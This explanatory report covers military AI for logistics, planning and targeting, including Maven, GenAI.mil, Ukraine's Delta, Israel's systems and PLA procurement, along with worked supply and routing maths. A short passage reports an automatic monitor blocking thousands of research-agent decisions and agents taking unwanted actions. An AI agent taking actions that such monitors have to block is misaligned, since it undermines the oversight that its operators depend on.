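# Military use of AI for logistics, planning and strategy before recursive self-improvement

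## What is non-self-improving AI, and how do armed forces plan and supply operations?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast how much fuel and ammunition they will need, merge intelligence from many sources, draft campaign plans and, more tentatively, advise on strategy. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses data and offers information or options to a person who decides. They are also non-self-improving, meaning their capability changes only when people retrain, replace or reconfigure them. In recursive self-improvement, by contrast, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human work.

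Writers use "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to a research note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, some apply the term whenever a model's capabilities help to make later models. Others require this feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others require growth that needs no people. By the loosest definition, the process began years ago, when programmers started pasting chatbot code into their work. The requirement "with little human work" is much stricter. It is close to what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which systems are capable of building their own successors.

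A model on a military network is a fixed version. Training sets its internal numbers and ordinary use doesn't change them, so a planner can ask it a thousand questions without making it more capable. The same version may give a better answer on Tuesday than on Monday because someone connected a new data feed overnight, but a better model arrives only when people install one. In August 2026, for example, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, according to an article in War on the Rocks. People also improved the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support platform, over a longer period. Its first trial with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but two years later it was central to how the corps chose targets. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's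 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) credit the corps with having operators and software engineers work together.

None of this depends on how the developer made the model. Even if AI wrote most of the code behind a new release, the copy in a headquarters stays as it is until people replace it. AI-assisted development can affect how good the replacement is and how soon it arrives.

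### The boundary in late 2026

AI is heavily involved in AI research, though people still supervise it, according to developers' own figures. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an index of AI's role in this research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and no measured area has reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI has published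 a measure of how much its researchers use AI, rather than the share of research AI does. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. The team's central estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The team attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice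 as fast with help from AI* reports that the team also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of pace unless staff overestimate their own productivity or something other than their effort determines the pace.

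A doubled pace need not be a self-sustaining one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would go on accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed the search for better algorithms. In their basic model the acceleration sustains itself if

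ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the models' capability. Each ε is an elasticity: the percentage change in the first quantity that follows from a 1% change in the second. The first term covers how far existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of new ones, and the product is the loop through the models. With the data available, the condition comes down to a threshold. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising.

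Two of the paper's authors call this calibration very loose in the METR note. It also predates METR's findings on Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal post, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the line that its safety policy draws for "dramatic" acceleration. That line is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that line. Both judgements can be right, since a developer that keeps adding staff and chips could double its pace without meeting Cunningham and colleagues' condition. People still direct the building of new models, but the margin is uncertain and appears to be shrinking.

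### From mission to order

Military planners distinguish three levels of war. At the tactical level, units fight single engagements, such as an artillery battery firing on a radar. At the strategic level, a government decides the war's aims and what resources to commit. At the operational level, between these two, headquarters plan campaigns, deciding for example which targets aircraft should strike in a given week or how shells will reach the guns during an advance.

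No commander can absorb everything that bears on such a decision, so armies divide the work among staff sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and other subjects. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. A logistics section's estimate might cover the shells each battalion holds and how fast the guns use them, and conclude that the eastern brigade can attack on Thursday but cannot continue past Saturday. Commanders need that judgement, but the US Army found, according to War on the Rocks, that they routinely leave briefings without the knowledge to decide because staffs present them with unrefined data.

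When a headquarters receives a mission, its staff works out what the mission requires and what limits apply. The staff then drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, and plays each one through against likely enemy responses. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into an order. Subordinate headquarters repeat the process for their own part of the plan.

The US cycle for planning air strikes allows 72 hours between a senior headquarters' guidance and the first flights, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Turning the guidance into a directive for the air force takes 12 hours. Staffs spend the next 24 hours developing and ranking targets. Matching weapons, aircraft and crews to those targets takes 30 hours, some of which overlap with the ranking. Staffs then take six hours to write the Air Tasking Order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period, and its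 companion documents on procedures and airspace. The order is due 12 hours before the flying starts.

The timeline dates from the Vietnam War. The study includes a first-hand account of how it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because moving a couple of dozen known targets up the list could take three or four days. Pilots can strike some unplanned targets sooner, but only with the few aircraft that commanders hold back for the purpose.

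### Five kinds of tool

Several quite different technologies go by the name of AI in these headquarters. They take in different things and go wrong in different ways.

| Tool | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | A goal and constraints, such as fuel, distance and time | The best plan it can find within the constraints | A neat answer to the wrong problem, because a constraint is missing or out of date |
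| Statistical forecasting | Past records, such as daily ammunition use | An estimate of future need, with a margin of uncertainty | A bad estimate once conditions stop resembling the past |
| Image recognition | Photographs, video, radar images | Labels and locations for objects | A missed or mislabelled object, such as a decoy counted as a launcher |
| Language model | Text: reports, orders, questions | Text: summaries, drafts, answers | Invented content, or different answers to the same question |
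| Agent | A goal, plus access to software tools | A series of completed steps | An early mistake carried into later steps, or an action nobody wanted |

Solvers are conventional programs of a kind that delivery companies have long used. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think allocating aircraft to missions is ideally suited to the scheduling methods that FedEx, UPS and Amazon use. One advantage of a solver is that it can report that no plan satisfies the constraints, whereas a language model asked for a plan will usually write one even when none does.

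Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tested the limits of language models by asking Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and trying it on a few. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but when they repeated one conversation on another day, it gave a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. They concluded that a language model on its own suits text analysis, question answering and paperwork, but would have to work with other tools to handle routes, stock levels and maintenance schedules. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models far surpass, so the study is a poor guide to how well current models write or reason. The conclusion about tools has held up better, because an agent is a language model that can use tools to solve planning problems, search a database or send a message.

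Connecting a model to tools makes its mistakes more serious, because its output is no longer just text for someone to read. The number of decisions matters too. Anthropic runs an automatic monitor over its own research agents. According to Mint, in August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Some of those blocks may not have been real errors, and a software company operates under different conditions from a battlefield. But in a military headquarters that hands thousands of small steps to agents, even a low error rate can likewise produce many errors as the number of steps grows.

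### One ammunition report through six functions

A decision-support system usually combines several of these tools. The literature has no agreed definition of such a system, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define it by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. Ammunition reports illustrate these functions. US Army artillery units submit a logistics status report, or LOGSTAT, listing their ammunition on hand, rate of use and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The study proposes bringing them into Maven as part of a wider resupply tool, which did not exist when the study was written.

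Suppose a battalion reports 300 shells and expects to fire 200 a day.

- **Ingest:** the system reads the report and links it to the battalion's position, its planned fire missions and the nearest supply points.
- **Generate:** it works out that the battalion will run dry halfway through the second day, and gives the logistics planner a warning with options for resupply.
- **Enable:** the planner builds a display to suit the problem, perhaps every battalion with less than two days' stock set against the threats on each road.
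- **Automate:** the system keeps a draft ammunition order up to date as the guns fire. Once the commander approves the order, it puts it in the required format and sends it.
- **Share:** the officers planning the next attack see the same figures, while an allied headquarters gets a version without the details it has no clearance to see.
- **Interface:** the system exchanges data directly with the Army's artillery control software and its logistics planning software, so nobody has to retype the numbers.

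Suppose the battalion really had 30 shells and a clerk typed 300. Every function would still run using the wrong number, and the planner's display would look just as convincing. A linked system could catch the error by checking the report against the record of rounds delivered and fired, but only if someone has built that check and the record is accurate.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe a "self-reinforcing technical cycle" in these systems, which could be confused with self-improvement. More data makes more sophisticated tools worth adding. Those tools make the data easier to use, so users ask for more of it. Each round of the cycle depends on people connecting a feed or installing a tool, and the models do not redesign themselves. In the two processes they studied, ammunition resupply and air tasking, they found that the main obstacle was access to data, ahead of software development.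 Individual units hold much of the data a resupply tool would need, in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that each unit formats differently.

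## Which armed forces use these tools, and for what?

The United States publishes more about its military AI than any other country, but most of this material covers contracts and user numbers, which don't show that a tool works. A defence ministry can announce a tool long before buying it, or buy it for people who rarely use it. Even heavy use doesn't prove that a tool has improved the work.

### Maven's spread

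The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. The first contract for the present platform, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, the contract initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in one region or field, such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's spending ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the platform had reached every combatant command by March 2026.

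The number of Maven users has also risen quickly. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives more than 20,000 for May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Mazol linked the increase to the Iran war, but the number had already grown two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. Unless the latest count is well above 100,000, the war sustained the growth but did not speed it up.

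These totals don't show how often people open the system. A Marine Corps figure is more informative because it covers a fixed period. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month in the summer of 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is about 3% of an active-duty force of roughly 170,000. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This is firmer evidence of routine use than a count of accounts, since units have to file those reports anyway.

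Access has since widened far beyond that group. The Marines' licence of August 2025 covered only certain commands, on one secret network. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has let every command, including the reserves, request accounts on any network its people may use. An unnamed source told Vincent that this includes the unclassified, secret and top-secret versions (*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

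The Pentagon also decided to make Maven permanent. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September, giving it formal approval and its own place in the budget. His memo moves the system's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and its contracts to an existing Army agreement. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

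Whether it met the September deadline is unclear. Officials were still describing the system's growth a week beforehand, and there seems to have been no public confirmation by 20 October, when Vincent reported on the Marine licences. The memo allows the Pentagon's research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if a step would disrupt the service.

Maven's main uses are still intelligence and targeting. A user selects an object that image recognition has flagged, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and sends the order from the same screen. Language-model tools answer questions about uploaded documents and help staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies.

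AI for logistics is further behind. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes work to add supply chains, force readiness and budgets to Maven, and reports that the Iran war exposed the need to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its logistics back through procurement to the early supply chain. So although every command has Maven, few should yet expect to be able to use it to work out whether a campaign can be supplied for six months.

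The clearest public evidence that Maven makes staffs more productive comes from exercises the XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even a fraction of that saving would be large. But the assessment compares an exercise with a war, and communications improved in the two decades between them. A saving in staff also doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Officials also cite the number of strikes in the Iran war, which is evidence of heavy use but not of accurate targeting.

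### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Any of the Pentagon's three million or more personnel can use the language models on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. The platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

Reports differ on what GenAI.mil's user figures count. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as 1.5 million daily users.

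The 1.5 million figure almost certainly counts everyone who had used the portal at least once. In February a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the portal had had 1.1 million "unique users" to date, a cumulative count. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) later wrote of the portal's first six months that over 1.6 million people "have used" it. If 1.5 million of them were daily users, more than nine in ten people who had tried the portal came back every day, which no workplace software is likely to achieve. The office also counted "tens of millions" of prompts over those six months, too few for 1.5 million daily users, who would pass 100 million in under ten weeks by sending just one prompt a day each.

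By September officials were giving a weekly figure. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. A weekly figure is better evidence of regular use, although that week may have been a peak, especially so soon after two well-known models arrived. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports about half a million "power users". The term has no standard meaning, but this figure is a more plausible guide than 1.5 million to how many people rely on the portal.

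The starting figure of 80,000 is also misleading. The Next Web gives it as the number of portal users at launch, but Stanley described it as the number of people in the department who used any AI before the rollout. The 80,000 and 1.5 million figures therefore count different groups, and the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes a message in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using the portal at once and said that AI should be part of their routine "every single day". Jacob Glassman, another research official, said staff were under pressure to use it, partly because the department had lost many experienced people. Training has lagged behind use. When Michael claimed 1.5 million users, 50,000 people had signed up for courses.

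### Paperwork, agents and missing error rates

Most of the work on GenAI.mil is administrative, such as drafting job descriptions, summarising meetings and preparing budgets. Michael said the portal was for "the average employee" and that he was not talking about those fighting in Central Command. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's military work, who likewise said that most of it is routine document work in personnel, logistics and contracting. Some of this affects operations indirectly. If a clerk finishes a supply contract a month sooner, the parts may arrive a month sooner.

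The evidence of benefit is anecdotal. Michael's example was a report to Congress that takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. Glassman described a short-handed team that used the portal for another such report and called the result its best in five years. Neither account covers who checked the reports for errors or how long that took. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what word processors saved over typewriters.

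Accuracy is easier to measure than efficiency. An auditor could take a few hundred documents that staff wrote with the portal's help and count the false statements. As of June 2026 the Pentagon had published no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessments of quality, according to The Next Web. The September updates again gave numbers of users, and no error rates appear to have come out since.

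Employees can also build their own agents on the portal, using a Google tool that takes instructions in ordinary language. They built more than 100,000 in under five weeks in spring 2026. The agents run on unclassified networks and typically do jobs such as drafting after-action reports and analysing operational data. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports an average of about 25,000 sessions a day. If that rate held once there were 100,000 agents, at least three in four went unused on a typical day. Many were presumably experiments, or did a job that comes up once a month.

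Later counts of agents are inconsistent. CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in the first six months, but soon afterwards Stanley said only "more than 100,000", according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do.

A separate project, Agent Network, would bring agents much closer to combat decisions. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026, with the Indo-Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. Commanders would still decide what to strike. Stanley called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.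 But it was still a plan when it was announced, with testing and operational evaluation yet to come, and the announcement is not evidence that any headquarters was using it.

### NATO, Britain, Ukraine and Israel

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the system would combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. It expected to start using the system within 30 days of announcing the purchase in April. There is little public evidence of how heavily NATO staffs rely on it.

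Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military decision-making, planning and targeting. The government said Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country and the two sides would look for defence opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Those figures were ambitions, but at the end of the year the Ministry of Defence gave firmer evidence of adoption by awarding Palantir a contract of about £240 million for data analysis to support decisions at every level, from strategy to live operations.

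Outside the United States, Ukraine has the strongest claim to daily use, because its forces built their main system, Delta, during a war. Delta grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began flying reconnaissance drones after Russia first invaded in 2014. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared live map, and units also use it to watch drone video and coordinate missions. The government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023, after soldiers had already used it in combat.

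Much of Delta is mapping and communication software rather than AI. One component, Avengers, uses AI to recognise vehicles in drone and camera footage. Ukrainian officials have said that it detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That would be more than 600,000 a year, far more vehicles than Russia has, so the figure must include many repeat sightings and perhaps false ones. It shows that the tool is heavily used but is weak evidence of its accuracy.

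Israel uses several decision-support systems, of which Fire Factory is the closest to operational planning. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that it calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule for the raids, which human operators then vet. Two other systems help produce targets. In *+972 Magazine*, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. His accounts, from 2023 and 2024, rest largely on unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputes the description of Lavender and says it is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. Both sides acknowledge that such a system exists, so its use is fairly certain, but they disagree about how much weight its output carried.

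### China and Russia

Most of the public evidence on China concerns what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants or has ordered. The CSET study *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined about 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Autonomous vehicles were the largest group. Other contracts covered maintenance and logistics, and a smaller number covered command and control. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The two totals can't be used to calculate growth because the studies selected their records differently.

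An award notice shows that a PLA organisation chose a supplier, but the product may have arrived late, failed its trials or never left a research institute. The records can also understate what the PLA has, since they leave out its most secret purchases. Published research is also weak evidence that the PLA uses a tool. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters also found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants language models. The laboratory system's speed doesn't show that its assessments were good or that a headquarters uses it.

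The PLA has a particular reason to want such tools. In its own publications, it criticizes officers for the "five incapables", which are the inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI, Kania raised the possibility that the PLA would use AI to make up for such weaknesses. This is plausible for staff work that follows rules. For example, an inexperienced officer can use a solver to check whether a brigade has enough fuel to reach a river.

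It is less convincing for judgement. An officer who can't read a situation will also struggle to notice when software gets it wrong, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data or experience. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese specialists, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the results. AI may therefore improve the PLA's routine planning before it does much to help its weakest commanders.

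The evidence on Russia is even weaker. Russia opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to centralise military information, and officials have spoken of using AI there. In 2025 the defence ministry was promoting Svod, a system meant to combine satellite, drone and other reconnaissance into a single picture for commanders and help them decide what to do. These accounts come mainly from officials and state media, who have reason to exaggerate. They show that Russia wants such a decision-support system and has worked on one, but they are weak evidence of how many units have it or whether it works in combat.

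## How does AI forecast, maintain and move supplies?

Supply staffs decide when to reorder stock, which parts to replace and how to get everything to the units that need it. Most software for this work relies on statistical forecasting and solvers, and much of the mathematics dates from the mid-twentieth century. Newer AI tools mostly add more data to these calculations and let people ask about the results in ordinary language.

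### When to order more shells

Suppose an artillery battery fires an average of 120 rounds a day and a delivery takes four days. The battery will fire about 480 rounds while it waits, so if it orders with exactly 480 left, it will run out before the delivery arrives about half the time. It has to order sooner, at a higher stock level called the reorder point.

How much sooner depends on how much daily use varies. Say its standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 40 rounds. Over four days the standard deviation is 80 rounds rather than 160, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If use follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations will cover the wait 95% of the time. The battery should therefore order when it is down to 480 + 1.645 × 80, or about 612 rounds.

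This assumes that the trucks always take four days. If delivery time varies too, the formula becomes

R = dL + z√(Lσ_d² + d²σ_L²)

where R is the reorder point, d is average daily use and L is the average delivery time in days. σ_d and σ_L are the standard deviations of daily use and delivery time, and z is 1.645 for a 95% target. With a standard deviation of one day in delivery time, the reorder point rises to about 717.

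| Situation | Reorder point |
|---|---|
| Delivery always takes four days | 612 |
| Delivery time varies by a standard deviation of one day | 717 |
| As above, but a better forecast halves the uncertainty in demand | 688 |
| Delivery time varies by only half a day, with the original demand forecast | 644 |
| Delivery time varies by one day, and stock reports are a day old | 846 |

AI can improve the demand forecast. A simple method averages recent demand, whereas a machine-learning model can also use the fire plan, the weather and enemy activity. But cutting the typical daily error from 40 rounds to 20 would reduce the stock needed by only about 29 rounds, while halving the variation in delivery time would reduce it by about 73. Delivery time matters more because each day of delay adds 120 rounds of demand for the stock to cover. That is more than the typical error in forecasting four days'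 demand.

The formula works well for warehouses, where delays cluster around an average, but enemy attacks can break that pattern. Suppose convoys always take four days, but the enemy destroys one in ten and a replacement takes another four. From the average and standard deviation of those delivery times, the formula gives 802 rounds, which would leave the battery short about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Meeting the 5% target would take 960. The formula also assumes that each day's firing is independent of the last, but a battle can last all week. If all four days were busy or quiet together, the first figure in the table would rise from 612 to 743.

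Simulation works better for such cases. A program simulates each departure, loss and arrival thousands of times and counts how often the battery runs out. The U.S. Marine Corps has explored combining simulation with solvers and machine learning in a "supply chain digital twin", a computer model of a physical supply chain on which planners could rehearse the logistics of a major operation. The main difficulty is choosing the loss rate, because there are no records of convoy losses for a future war.

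### Replacing parts before they fail

Crews can run a part until it breaks, or replace it on a schedule, such as changing a tyre every 30,000 miles. Predictive maintenance instead uses sensor readings and past failures to estimate when a particular part will fail. It doesn't always require AI, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sometimes it's enough to check whether a vibration reading is above a fixed limit.

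Failures are rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 parts will fail in the next month, a model that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound parts will correctly flag 16 parts and wrongly flag 49. About one in four of the 65 alarms is right, and the model misses four failures.

If crews replace every flagged part, they do 65 early replacements to prevent 16 failures. That is worthwhile when a failure costs more than about four times as much as an early replacement, which is clearly true for a helicopter gearbox but not for a truck's headlamp. A quick inspection before each replacement would make the alarms worth acting on for many more parts.

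Reducing false alarms would increase mechanics' trust more than catching more failures would. If the model flagged only 1% of sound parts, about 16 of its 26 alarms would be right. If it caught every failure but still flagged 5% of sound parts, 20 of its 69 alarms would be right. GAO cites an airline's claim that more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. With failures as rare as in this example, a model would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 sound parts to match that. So the airline's model either flags very few sound parts or monitors parts that fail more often.

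Alarms also create demand for spares. In the example, crews who acted on every alarm would want 65 parts in a month when only 20 were going to fail. When GAO visited, Air Force officials said they had no spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. Many military parts go back to a depot for overhaul after they fail, but a crew that asks for a replacement early hasn't yet sent in the old part.

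### What the armed services can show for it

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and in 2007 told the services to start using it. In 2022 GAO found that the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the practice was not fully in use on any weapon system, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*. One official told the inspector general's auditors that a lack of good data was among the main obstacles.

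The services reported successes to GAO. Army officials credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents and described an Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a faulty gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Marines said that after 18 months their amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of action and needed 69% fewer maintenance hours, although availability rose by only 6%. The Navy reported that after it introduced a monitoring tool in 2019, pilots had about 80% fewer episodes of low oxygen, pressure changes or similar problems.

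Individual catches like the gearbox are the most convincing evidence, because mechanics can open the part and inspect it. Savings are much harder to check, because an avoided cost is always an estimate of what somebody would otherwise have spent. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years and freed about 5,300 maintenance hours. On Chinooks it reported only $24 million but about 6,200 hours, so most of the Black Hawk savings must have come from something other than labour, such as parts or avoided accidents.

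Army officials told GAO that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. Only the Navy had designed measures to show this. It aimed to cut the unplanned share of F/A-18 maintenance from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025.

GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance and had closed nine by January 2026. Six of the remaining seven are about measuring or monitoring results. The Navy has since built a dashboard and ordered annual reporting, but the Army does not expect its first formal predictive maintenance programmes until the 2027 fiscal year. The services still cannot show how much predictive maintenance improves overall readiness, more than two decades after the first policy on it.

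Fleet-wide readiness doesn't suggest a large gain from predictive maintenance either. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that the share of equipment fit for its missions has declined, amid maintenance delays, parts shortages and too few trained people. The decline might have been worse without predictive maintenance, but better measures would be needed to show that.

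Air Force officials describe most of their AI work on maintenance as experimentation or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Forecasting software already helps maintain engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and officials expect to bring AI tools to the B-52 bomber within a year. Old aircraft are attractive candidates because they have decades of maintenance records, but Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees the bomber programmes, said making good use of such records is "very difficult to do in practice".

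### Choosing a route

Once a staff knows what to send, it has to choose vehicles and roads. It can treat this as a constrained optimisation problem by setting an objective, such as using the fewest truck-hours, and the constraints that every plan must meet. A solver then searches for the best values of the variables, such as the number of trucks on each road.

Say a battery needs six truckloads today. The short road takes two hours, but its bridge can bear only four trucks a day. The long road takes five hours. With x trucks on the short road and y on the long one, the problem is to

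minimise 2x + 5y

subject to x + y ≥ 6 and x ≤ 4, with x and y whole numbers of zero or more.

The best plan sends four trucks by the short road and two by the long one, using 18 truck-hours.

Now suppose that the enemy destroys one truck in five on the short road and one in 50 on the long road. For six loads to arrive on average, the first constraint becomes 0.8x + 0.98y ≥ 6. The plan that uses the fewest truck-hours, 23, now sends four trucks by the short road and three by the long one. But under this plan, at least six trucks will get through only about 79% of the time. Sending all seven by the long road takes 35 truck-hours and raises that chance to about 99%.

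The choice also depends on how much the staff values its drivers and trucks. The mixed plan loses an average of 0.86 trucks, and the long-road plan loses 0.14. If the objective counts a lost truck and its crew as worse than about 17 extra truck-hours, the long road is the better choice even without the stricter guarantee. A commander should judge how many truck-hours a loss is worth, and if nobody enters a figure, the solver will give losses no weight.

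A planner can choose between two roads without a computer, but the number of possible plans grows very fast as stops are added. A truck can visit ten stops in about 3.6 million different orders, and 20 stops in more than two quintillion. Exact solvers avoid checking every plan by discarding whole groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far. Faster methods start with a reasonable plan and keep swapping stops as long as that improves it. They usually find a good plan but cannot prove that it is the best.

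In contested logistics, an enemy attacks or disrupts routes, depots and networks, so the constraints can change while supplies are in transit. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* proposes tools that would monitor ports, redirect ships when a port closes and schedule beach landings instead. A solver could make these changes quickly, but only if someone reports the closure, and the enemy has a strong incentive to interfere with those reports.

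### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

The best-known success in military logistics AI is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), sponsored by DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Contractors had a prototype working about eight weeks after the military asked for one in late 1990. Planners used it in the 1991 Gulf War to help move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

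Planners recorded a deployment as a very long list of units and cargo, each with an origin, destination and date. To check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time, they ran a separate simulation, which they had to rerun after every change to the list. DART combined the list and the simulation on a workstation. A planner could delay one division's sailing and soon see what else would be late. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, the tool handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that would have taken weeks with older methods.

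The textbook also repeats DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. The claim has circulated since then with different timings. In one version, DART repaid the money within months, and in another it had done so by 1995.

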